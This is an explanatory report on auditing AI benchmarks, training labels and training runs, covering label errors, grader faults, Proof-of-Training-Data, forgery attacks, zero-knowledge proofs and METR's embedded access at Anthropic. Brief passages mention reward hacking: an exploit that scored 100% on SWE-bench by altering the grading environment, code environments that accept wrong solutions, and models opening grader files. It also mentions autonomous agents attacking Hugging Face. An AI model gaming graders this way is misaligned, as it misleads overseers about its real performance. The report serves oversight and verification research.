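A crawler cannot collect test questions that nobody has published, so an auditor has less reason to search the corpus for them. Opus 4.5 had trained on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of recognising patterns in coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, therefore tested the model on private puzzles, and it scored 80.0%. Training on the public puzzles may have helped the model solve the private ones, but it could not have copied their answers from the web.

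The public then has to trust the owner of the test to keep the questions secret and treat all developers equally. It also has to trust the developers, because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, and the developer could store them and train its next model on them.

Outsiders also can't check a private test for faulty questions. Engineers found the errors in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro by reading the tasks, and a private test with equally bad tasks might stay in use for years. OpenAI now recommends privately written tests, but its own audits are a good reason to let independent reviewers see the questions under a confidentiality agreement.

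An owner could also publish a hash commitment to the questions and answers before testing any models, then release both when it retires the test. Anyone could then confirm that the owner had not changed them after seeing the scores, and check whether the answers were right.

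## Wrong labels in tests, preference data and training tasks

Label errors matter in smaller datasets, where a person or a program has stated the right answer. These include tests with an answer key, demonstrations for the model to imitate, pairs of answers with one marked as better, and tasks that software grades automatically. Errors in an answer key distort a model's score, and errors in training labels cause it to learn the wrong behavior. A web page about adding fractions may also contain a mistake, but it has no label in pretraining, where the model only learns to predict the next token.

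### Mistakes, disagreements and faulty graders

Some labels are false. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, has a logic question that labels one formula correct and another incorrect, although they differ only by a pair of brackets that doesn't change the meaning.

Other labels are matters of judgement. If someone asks a chatbot for a recipe, one rater may prefer a short answer and another a detailed one, and neither is wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts disagreements between raters into ten categories. Most of the disagreements came from vague requests or differing tastes in style, not carelessness.

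An automatic grader can also reject good work or accept bad work. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks without solving any tasks. The official graders ran their tests in an environment that the submission could alter, and relied on the output.

An auditor should count these problems separately. A 60–40 split among raters may need no correction at all, but a broken grader does.

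### How confident learning finds suspect labels

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so auditors often use software to choose which labels people should check. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) did this for ten well-known image, text and audio datasets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, using a method called confident learning.

Suppose the data consists of 10,000 labelled animal photos. The auditor trains a model on some of them and has it predict the labels of the rest, then repeats this with different groups until every photo has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. The threshold for each animal is the average probability that the model gives to that label on the photos that carry it. A photo labelled "cheetah" counts as a probable tiger if its tiger probability is above the tiger threshold.

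The auditor estimates the share of wrong labels by counting such cases for every pair of animals. If the estimate is 3%, the auditor flags the 300 photos with the lowest margin, which is the model's probability for the given label minus its highest probability for any other label. A photo labeled "cheetah" has a margin of −0.85 if the model's probability is 5% for cheetah and 90% for tiger.

Northcutt and colleagues then showed each flagged item to five crowd workers, except in the two largest datasets, where they used a random sample of the flagged items. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The error rate averaged 3.3% across the datasets, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of doodles. These figures are minimums because nobody checked the labels that the software had not flagged.

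On average, only 51% of the flagged labels turned out to be wrong. The software flagged one correctly labelled photo of an airplane because it was taken from the cockpit. Even when a label was wrong, the right one was often unclear. For ImageNet, a large photo collection, a majority of workers accepted the software's suggested label for only 1,428 of 2,916 confirmed errors. The method can also miss an error if the model makes the same mistake as the original rater.

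Newer tools have a similar weakness. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged major problems in 25.7% of them. When they tested the tool with an older Claude model on three benchmarks that had lists of known defects, only 41% to 58% of its findings clearly matched a listed defect. Some of the other findings may be real, but the 25.7% is better read as the share of tasks that are suspect than as an error rate. Only specialists can judge a suspect answer in a field like organic chemistry, whereas crowd workers can check whether an image shows an airplane.

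### Virology questions in MMLU

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), fourteen experts reviewed 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and looked up the original source where they could. They estimated that 6.49% of all questions had errors, and that 57% of those in virology did. The answer key was wrong for about a third of the virology questions, and most of the other faulty ones were unclear.

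Leaving out the faulty virology questions raised the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 57% to 93%, and its rank from 16th to first. The new ranking is fragile, though, because only 43 questions were left and a single question separated first place from fifth.

### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology answers against published research, using an AI agent and outside experts. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse found about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 text-only questions. The literature contradicted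 around 30% of the answers and supported around 50%, and the rest depended on interpretation.

HLE's makers responded in their *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They acknowledged that they had not expected reviewers to fully verify every solution. From an audit of 200 questions, they estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers. For a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%. It rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which is close to FutureHouse's result. The makers also argued that some answers come from contributors' laboratory experience and aren't in the literature.

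The reply explains much of the gap, but 18% is still almost one answer in five. An outsider also cannot check an answer based on unpublished experience.

HLE's selection method probably increased its error rate. It accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, and a model will usually be marked wrong when the official answer is false. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter and went on to human review. If 3% of the attempts (2,100) had a false answer and the models missed all of those, they would make up 16% of the questions reviewed.

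In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the entire test for Alibaba. They kept 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and classified 689 as uncertain. Some corrections changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect the score, so the 73% of questions that were corrected or classified as uncertain did not all have wrong answers. Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version, but the reviewers used models' answers as part of their evidence, so some corrections may have favoured the models.

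### Preference labels

Much of the research on errors in preference data uses HH-RLHF, a collection of about 170,000 pairs of chatbot answers that Anthropic published in 2022. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that people who judged 100 random pairs again without seeing the original labels disagreed with 33 of those labels, even though they could call a tie. With so few pairs, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from 24% to 42%. A disagreement also doesn't prove that the original label was wrong, because people differ about what makes an answer helpful.

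Another test is whether changing the labels improves a model trained on them. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a model trained to predict preferences disagreed with. A chatbot trained on the original data beat a baseline in 51.0% of comparisons, and one trained with those labels reversed beat it in 55.7%. The reversals therefore probably fixed more labels than they broke, but the result doesn't show which labels were wrong.

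In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for labels that contradict each other. They measured the probability a model gave each label before and after showing it a similar labelled example. A sharp drop in probability suggests that one of the two labels is wrong.

They also tried a version of this on HelpSteer2, a set of answers that people had graded from 0 to 4. The software picked out 70 pairs of similar answers, one with the top grade and one with a very low grade. An AI judge found that the grades contradicted each other in 18 of these pairs, compared with 4 of 70 randomly chosen pairs. Some answers with top grades contained invented citations or wrong dates.

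The comparison with random pairs shows that the method finds more errors than chance, but not that the AI judge is right. For HH-RLHF's test set, the researchers used judges from three model families. Models trained on preference data disagreed with the original label on 73% to 83% of the errors that the judges confirmed, and on 87% to 95% when all three judges agreed, but this is still only agreement among models.

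### Graders that reject good code and accept bad code

Code is easier to audit because an auditor can run it. SWE-bench's hidden tests sometimes reject correct fixes. SWE-Gym is a public set of training tasks in the same style. For *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol checked 2,265 SWE-Gym tasks for the same fault.

When either model suspected that a test required an unnecessary detail, each wrote a fix that followed the task description but differed in that detail, and ran the tests on it. They then reviewed each other's work and debated many of the cases where they disagreed. The audit concluded that the tests in 1,091 tasks (48%) reject correct fixes, and the models agreed on 963 of these tasks. Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative fixes, but the claim that those fixes are correct rests on the models' judgement.

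Tests also commonly accept wrong solutions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the training set R2E-Gym, and found that 25% to 28.5% accepted at least one wrong solution. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) examined 106 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site, and identified 589 faulty programs that had passed the tests for 74 of them. People checked 203 of these findings and overturned none.

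It is less clear how much these faults harm a model. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on short Python exercises. One group got its rewards from the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other from a set of about 105. The weaker tests inflated the first group's training score by 8.4 percentage points, but on new exercises the groups differed by only 0.2 points. The training was short and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

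Demonstrations can contain wrong code too. In *X-Coder* (2026), auditors checked 150 random tasks from a set of model-written programming problems and found that 12.7% of the reference solutions were wrong. The expected test results were wrong equally often, and 94% of those errors occurred because the software had left the expected result blank. A simple filter could remove all the blank results, but the auditors would not have learned this from the error rate alone.

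### Estimating an error rate from 1,000 labels

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 labels at random and experts find that 32 are wrong. The estimated error rate is 3.2%. Its standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*:

√(0.032 × 0.968 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0056

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.1 percentage points, in each direction, so the true rate is probably between 2.1% and 4.3%.

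This assumes that the experts make no mistakes. Suppose they miss 20% of the wrong labels and mistakenly reject 1% of the correct ones. If the true rate is *r*, they will mark this share as wrong:

0.8*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*) = 0.032

Solving for *r* gives 0.022/0.79, or 2.8%. About 10 of the 32 "errors" would be false alarms, and the experts would have missed about six real errors.

| Wrong labels missed | Correct labels rejected | Estimated error rate | 95% interval |
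|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.2% | 2.1–4.3% |
| 20% | 0% | 4.0% | 2.6–5.4% |
| 20% | 1% | 2.8% | 1.4–4.2% |
| 20% | 2% | 1.5% | 0.1–2.9% |

False alarms have a large effect because the experts see so many correct labels that they could reject by mistake. To estimate both kinds of mistake, the auditor can ask a second, stronger panel to review the 32 rejected labels and a random sample of the other 968. The intervals in the table assume that the experts' error rates are known exactly, so they would be wider if they included the uncertainty in those rates.

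A low overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate in a subgroup. Suppose 1% of the labels concern drug doses and half of those are wrong, while 2.7% of all other labels are wrong. The overall error rate is still about 3.2%. A random sample of 1,000 labels would include only about ten dose labels, and an auditor could easily overlook the five or so wrong ones among about 32 errors. An auditor who sampled 100 dose labels separately would find about 50 errors and could estimate that group's error rate at between 40% and 60%.

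An overall estimate from such separate samples has to weight each group's result by the group's size. Gema and colleagues reviewed 100 MMLU questions from each subject, whether the subject was small or large. More than 9% of the questions they reviewed had errors, but their estimate for the whole test, weighted by subject size, was lower.

Errors can also cancel out in an average. In *CodeAssay* (2026), repairing a programming benchmark changed the verdict on 170 of 1,890 programs (9.0%). Of these, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the overall pass rate rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

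### What an auditor needs from the developer

As with documents, auditors have to draw the sample themselves, from the labels the developer used in training. They also need the raters' instructions, because a label that looks wrong may follow them exactly. In that case the fault is in the instructions and probably affects many other labels.

Individual votes show whether the raters split three to two or all agreed, which the final label does not. If the votes are linked to raters, they also show whether each person judges similar prompts consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the typical rater in two widely used datasets was routinely inconsistent, so removing a few careless raters would not solve the problem.

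To check automatic grading, the auditor needs the grader's code, a working copy of the environment it runs in, and logs of the attempts it scored. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes how a developer used such logs to audit its own graders in 147 training environments. The developer searched for attempts in which the model had opened the grader's files, and for large clusters of identical scores, which can mean that the same fixed answer earns credit every time. It also reconstructed what the model had done in the three best attempts in each environment.

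As of early December 2026, no frontier company had publicly reported giving outside auditors all of this for a current model. HH-RLHF is an old dataset, and its public files contain only the preferred and rejected answers, not individual votes. Outsiders have therefore measured label error mainly in public datasets, and error rates in frontier companies' private data could be higher or lower.

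## Proof-of-Training-Data: checking a record of the training run

An auditor who receives a developer's corpus and labels still has to find out whether the model was trained on those files. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) formalizes this problem as Proof-of-Training-Data. A developer claims that training on a dataset D produced a model's final weights W. The auditor should almost always accept a true claim and almost always reject a false one, even if the developer has used a lot of computing power to deceive the auditor.

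Choi and colleagues have the developer give the auditor a training transcript, the detailed record of the run. The auditor runs tests that need little computation on every part of the transcript, and tests that need more on a few parts. Repeating the whole run for every model would take a government as much computing power as all developers combined, and the results would not match exactly because ordinary training involves small, unpredictable rounding differences.

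### A seed computed from the data

Training normally starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. A dishonest developer could exploit both. After training on forbidden data, it could falsely claim that the run's random starting weights were very close to the final weights W, so that training on a little permitted data would lead to W. It could also choose or reorder documents so that each update moves the weights where the developer wants them.

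Choi and colleagues remove this freedom by computing the seed, the number that drives the random choices, from the data itself:

*s* = H(H(*d*₁) ∘ H(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ H(*dₐ*) ∘ *r*)

Here H is a hash function, *d*₁ to *dₐ* are the documents, and ∘ means joining strings end to end. The developer picks *r*, a 32-bit random number, so that it can train on the same data more than once. Public random number generators then turn *s* into the starting weights and the order of the documents. The developer leaves the last documents in that order out of training, and the auditor uses them for comparison.

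Changing one comma in one document gives a different seed, and so unrelated starting weights and a different order of documents. The developer has to fix the whole dataset before it can know what weights the model will have when it reaches a given document, so it can't tailor the document to those weights. An auditor can recompute the seed from the document hashes alone. The argument that nobody could search for a seed that leads to W is informal, and a full proof remains for later research. A developer also has to adopt the scheme before training, so auditors can't use it to check existing models.

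### The trace of recent documents

The checkpoints divide the run into segments. If a checkpoint really came from training on the segment before it, the model should predict that segment's documents unusually well. Choi and colleagues measure this with the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts a document better. A document's memorisation score is:

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss of *W* on held-out documents − loss of *W* on *d*

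The change in the score from one checkpoint to the next is:

Δ*M*(*d*, *i*) = *M*(*d*, *Wᵢ*) − *M*(*d*, *Wᵢ*₋₁)

For example, the loss on a document might fall from 3.1 to 2.8 over a segment while the average on held-out documents stays at 3.2. The document's score would then rise from 0.1 to 0.4, so Δ*M* would be 0.3. In the experiments, the average score peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the documents and then slowly fell.

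This lets the auditor check the order of the data. If the claimed order were false, about half of the documents sampled from a segment would have a Δ*M* above the median for all the training data. If 70 out of 100 are above it, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 4 in 100,000.

The auditor uses a similar test to check for documents that the developer listed but skipped. The auditor finds the 10th percentile of Δ*M* among held-out documents, then measures what share of the listed documents fall below that value. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below it. If 4% of all listed documents do, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the list (4% divided by 10%).

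The most reliable check is segment retraining. The auditor loads checkpoint *Wᵢ*₋₁, trains it on the listed data and compares the result, *Ŵᵢ*, with the reported checkpoint:

error = ‖*Ŵᵢ* − *Wᵢ*‖ / ½(‖*Ŵᵢ* − *Wᵢ*₋₁‖ + ‖*Wᵢ* − *Wᵢ*₋₁‖)

The bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. If both versions moved 100 units from the old checkpoint and ended up 1 unit apart, the error is 1%. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is no larger than hardware noise would cause.

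### Which false records the tests caught

The main experiments used GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The team saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments, and then created four kinds of false record.

| False record | Memorisation tests | Distance between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Two different runs joined together | Caught: the later checkpoints had no memory of the earlier data | Caught: a sudden jump |
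| Invented checkpoints that bridge such a jump in small steps | Caught with 1% of the data | Designed to avoid a jump |
| Undeclared data added to one segment | Missed | Caught: a suspicious spike |
| Listed data skipped in one segment | Caught with 1% of the data, even when only 5% was missing | Not the main test |

The memorisation tests missed added data because the auditor can only test documents it knows about. Retraining did reveal the additions, both when the team added 50% more web text to a segment and when it added 5% code from GitHub. A developer could avoid the spike by skipping as many listed documents as it secretly adds. The auditor would then have to notice that the model wasn't trained on the skipped documents.

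The team also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Memorization of recent data was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for audits of frontier models. The effect was weaker near the end of training, when each update changes the weights less.

The tests added about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. For each segment, the auditor takes three samples of documents, each 1% of the segment's size: one from the segment, one from the held-out documents and one from all the training data. The auditor calculates losses for the first sample at two checkpoints and for the other two samples at one, which makes four sets of losses. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3. This doesn't include retraining, which adds another 5.6% for each of the 18 segments the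 auditor retrains.

### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal and acknowledge that the tests cannot detect a small amount of added data. An auditor therefore cannot use them to answer many questions people care about, such as whether a developer used one copyrighted book or whether someone inserted a few hundred poisoned documents. The tests could also miss small direct edits to the weights.

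The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. These attempts are part of the training data, but the model generates them during training, so the developer cannot hash them in advance. If data arrives in large batches, the developer can compute a new seed for each batch, but the method would still leave out much of a frontier model's post-training.

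The auditor also sees the developer's data, code and weights, and needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. A developer with unusual or very expensive machines might have no auditor who could do this. "Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" suggests that such a developer could retrain a segment itself and save checkpoints more often. The auditor would then repeat the procedure on the shorter segments until one was short enough for the auditor to retrain.

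### Retraining 20 segments out of 1,000

A developer that spreads its undeclared data thinly has a good chance of escaping a random check. Suppose 1% of the segments contain such data and the auditor retrains 20 segments chosen at random. The chance of picking at least one bad segment is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁰ ≈ 18%

If 10 of a run's 1,000 segments contain undeclared data, an auditor who retrains 20 different segments at random has an 18.4% chance of finding at least one of the 10. This takes 2% of the compute used for the original training. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to retrain about 260 segments, more than a quarter of the run. If the developer put all its undeclared data into a single segment, 20 random picks would find it only 2% of the time. These figures assume that retraining such a segment always exposes the undeclared data.

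Auditors could improve the odds by looking first at segments that seem unusual. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested this for outsourced fine-tuning. The provider records each step's loss and the size of the change in the weights, then seals the records with hashes. The auditor then chooses which steps to replay, favoring those that look unusual. In 200-step runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the steps that looked unusual included 9 of the 15 where the provider had used the wrong learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 where it had skipped the update.

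This approach cut audit time by 49% and 67% compared with purely random checks in two tests with wrong learning rates, but increased it by 38% in the test with skipped updates. Whether it saves time therefore depends on what the provider did. The provider also writes the records that guide the search, so it could smooth out the suspicious numbers.

### Replaying a run exactly

If replaying a step gives slightly different weights each time, an auditor has to tolerate small errors and might therefore miss a small addition of data. The weights differ because computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ in the last digits from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and processors that add numbers in parallel don't all use the same order.

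In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at Gensyn trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. They published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for each step. They also fixed the order of every addition, so anyone who replays a step on a consumer graphics card or an Apple laptop should get exactly the same numbers as the original cluster of 48 processors. Adding one document to a step would change the result.

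This precision made training about five times as expensive as with standard software. Someone also has to replay the right step, and the run had 80,957 steps. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will each check a few. Users might do that for a small open model, but they couldn't do it for a frontier model unless the company first published its training data.

Exact replay on a single type of hardware takes much less computation. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. But this approach requires the auditor to have the same kind of chips as the developer, which was one of the original difficulties.

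*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves the checking into the training run. A program on the developer's machines signs a record of every update, including hashes of the data and a compact summary of the weights, and replays a random 1% of the updates as training proceeds. With a 2-billion-parameter model, this made training take at most 1.19 times as long. An auditor with the training data can use the record to check whether a given document was used.

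Their system caught nearly all additions large enough to matter, which the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues could not do reliably. However, the tests of the system used added data spread evenly over the run. If 250 bad documents each fall in a different update, replaying 1% of the updates has about a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If they all fall in one update, the chance is 1%, though bunching them together might also make the attack less effective. The system also relies on the developer being unable to copy or alter the signing program, which runs on the developer's own computers.

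### Forged batches

A more basic objection is that different data can produce the same weights. In each update, the training program averages the changes computed from the individual documents. In a model with a single parameter, one document might give a change of +3 and another +5, which average to +4. Two other documents that give +2 and +6 would produce the same update. A developer could therefore train on the first pair and list the second pair in its records.

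Real models have millions or billions of parameters, and a forger has to match the change in all of them at once. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, did this approximately by drawing many random batches of other training examples and keeping the one whose update came closest. The false batch passes if the auditor tolerates small errors. They concluded that neither the final weights nor a log of the training can prove that an example was absent. A developer can only claim that it followed a certain process and let someone audit that process. The substitute training logs that Kong and colleagues proposed as a defence against membership inference also rely on replacing batches with others that produce similar updates.

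Later researchers have found the attack much weaker in practice. Teodora Baluta and colleagues argued that auditors who have the original hardware and software should accept no error, and proved that existing forgeries cannot meet that standard. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) considered auditors who have to allow for hardware noise. They measured that noise in several types of model and found that the errors left by forged batches were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who sets a sensible tolerance would reject those forgeries.

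Suliman and colleagues also looked for exact forgeries. There can be infinitely many mathematical solutions, but almost all are useless because they aren't valid data. A forged photo, for example, needs pixel values between 0 and 255. The researchers suspect that finding a valid solution may be infeasible even for simple models, but they have not proved it.

*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) calculates how rare forgeries are. If a data point consists of *d* numbers and the forged update must be within ε of the real one, the share of possible data that works shrinks in proportion to ε^((*d* − *r*)/2) or faster, where *r* is less than *d* and depends on the model. With *d* − *r* = 100, making the tolerance ten times stricter makes forgeries at least 10⁵⁰ times rarer. Rarity alone doesn't rule out an attack, because a forger searches for data instead of drawing it at random.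 The paper argues that the forged data would have to look so odd that statistical tests could detect it.

The seed from Choi and colleagues makes forgery harder still. If a forger replaces one document in the dataset, the seed changes, and so do the required starting weights and the order of all the other documents. The forger would then have to show that this different run produced the same checkpoints.

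Together, the replies make forging look impractical when the developer has fixed its seed in this way and the auditor can replay steps almost exactly. The weights alone still don't show that a text was absent from training. An auditor can conclude that a certain list of documents produced W and that a given novel is not on the list, but another document on the list might still quote half of the novel.

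### Zero-knowledge proofs

All of these checks require the auditor to see at least some of the data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof, a short mathematical certificate that a computation was done correctly, would avoid this because it reveals nothing about the private inputs. In principle, a developer could publish hashes of its dataset and weights and prove that training on that dataset had produced those weights.

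This is much harder for training than for using a finished model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that training is long, often involves randomness, and has steps that depend on earlier ones. Kaizen, one of the few systems that prove full training updates, takes about 15 minutes per update for an image model with 10 million parameters. Proving the 80,957 steps of Gensyn's run would take more than two years even if each step took no longer for Gensyn's model, which is 160 times larger.

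Researchers have made progress by proving narrower claims. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets a developer prove that a finished model has a certain loss, or another agreed score, on text that an auditor chooses. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the text, so the developer can't adjust the model to fit it. Although the paper has "proof of training" in its title, the system doesn't prove anything about the training data, or even that any training took place.

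For 512 tokens of text, the reported proving times are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The team calculated these times by adding up separate measurements of the main operations, made on artificial data with the same dimensions as real models. It did not time a complete proof for a real model. The team also warns against treating a certificate as a guarantee of provenance.

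zkLLMPoT could still help a publisher that cannot get token probabilities from a closed model. The developer could use it to prove the model's loss on a page of the publisher's book while keeping the weights secret. But a low loss would be as ambiguous as in any other membership inference test.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove facts about the data used in fine-tuning, for methods that adjust only a small set of added parameters. The developer commits to a manifest that lists the data sources, how they were processed, their licences, and quotas for how much of each kind of data training may use. The proof then links every batch to the manifest and shows that the updates followed the declared method within the quotas. A customer could, for instance, require that no more than 5% of the examples come from a certain source.

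Each step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. Checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds. The proofs use simplified arithmetic, which made the fine-tuned models slightly worse.

### The 36-month estimate for frontier models

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a design in which the developer publishes hashes of the dataset, starting weights and model design before training. During training, the developer's chips hash intermediate results at every step. A device owned by the auditor also hashes the traffic on the cables between machines, so that the developer can't invent records of computations that never happened. The auditor later picks steps at random, and picks at random which numbers to check within them. The developer then reruns those steps and proves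 that the numbers are right. The paper estimates that a proof of concept for frontier pretraining could be ready in about 36 months, which would be mid-2029.

The design takes little work because the auditor checks only samples. By the same formula as for retrained segments, an auditor who checks 4,605 random entries from a table of results would almost certainly detect an error that affects 1% of the table's entries. Errors that affect far fewer entries could go unnoticed.

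The paper projects that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the increase would come from making the computation repeatable, which added 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight processors.

The timetable depends on solving thirteen open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust each weight, in the arithmetic the chips actually use. Nobody had done this even for a language model with a million parameters, and the authors acknowledge that failure would force them to redesign the system.

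The proof of concept would also cover only the simplest kind of pretraining. It would leave out reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Many leading models are mixture-of-experts models, so 36 months is best read as an optimistic estimate for a first demonstration.

### Trusted hardware

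Another way to keep data private is to run the check in a part of a chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip signs a statement of which program ran there, which is called hardware attestation. This method is far faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip does the calculation normally.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) applies the idea to a company's private files by having a language model act as the auditor and read them through a controlled connection. The system hashes each file the model opens and includes the hash in the signed result, so the company can't later claim that the answer referred to another version. The outside party gets the answer but not the reasons for it. In the prototype, the company under audit chooses the language model and provides access to it, which is unusual for an independent audit.

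The guarantee holds only if the chip and its built-in software can be trusted. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a handful of manufacturers control the designs, so everyone has to trust those firms and their suppliers. Rival governments may refuse to do so. An attacker who tampers with the built-in software or the supply chain could make a machine sign false statements. The developer also usually keeps the machines in its own building and has plenty of time to look for a flaw. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect chips designed for this kind of verification to take six to ten years to reach regulators.

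Even trusted hardware that works perfectly only confirms which program it ran and on what inputs. Akgül and colleagues point out that such hardware alone can't settle a dispute about which data a developer used or whether the training followed the agreed policy. They would use trusted hardware to control access to the data and zero-knowledge proofs to check the calculations.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests two ways to make a transcript harder to fake. Individual chips could occasionally save a signed hash of the weights in their memory, and the developer's transcript would later have to account for these hashes. Both sides could then rerun parts of the training in a data centre they both trust. The report estimates that chip logging will take one to five years to develop. The logs would give an auditor evidence recorded during training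 rather than written by the developer afterwards, provided that they are accurate.

### Valid records of bad data

Even a perfect proof that a model's weights came from a given dataset doesn't show that the developer obtained the data lawfully. A file has the same hash whether the developer bought it or downloaded it from a pirate site. An auditor would need outside evidence, such as the download and purchase records in the Anthropic case, and a legal judgement about what that evidence means.

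A proof also doesn't check the developer's description of the data. If the manifest lists a scraped news archive as licensed, the system of Akgül and colleagues will count the archive towards the quota it enforces for licensed news. Someone would have to read the licence to find the mistake. Xia and colleagues also treat harmful data that the provider has openly included as out of scope, since training on it doesn't violate any of the agreed steps.

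An exact replay of the training run also doesn't reveal wrong answers in the training data. If the answer key for a set of training problems gives 7 × 8 as 54, the replay will reward the model for answering 54, and the auditor's weights will match the developer's exactly.

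## Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Even with a perfect record of a training run, an outside auditor would need access inside the company to read the licences, logs and messages behind it. Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders in during 2026, but to assess the safety of their models, not the origin of the data.

Until recently, outside testers usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing at that stage could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development. One example was an attack by OpenAI's autonomous agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised something similar.

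### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is dangerous or commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Anthropic instead lets evaluators see such material and publish their conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was the first to receive this access.

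Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

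Anthropic does not pay METR for this work. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees and gets its money from individuals, charities and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

METR's first long assessment had begun in August, before the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. The team held about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

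Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR could at least publish a table of the important evidence it was and was not able to discuss.

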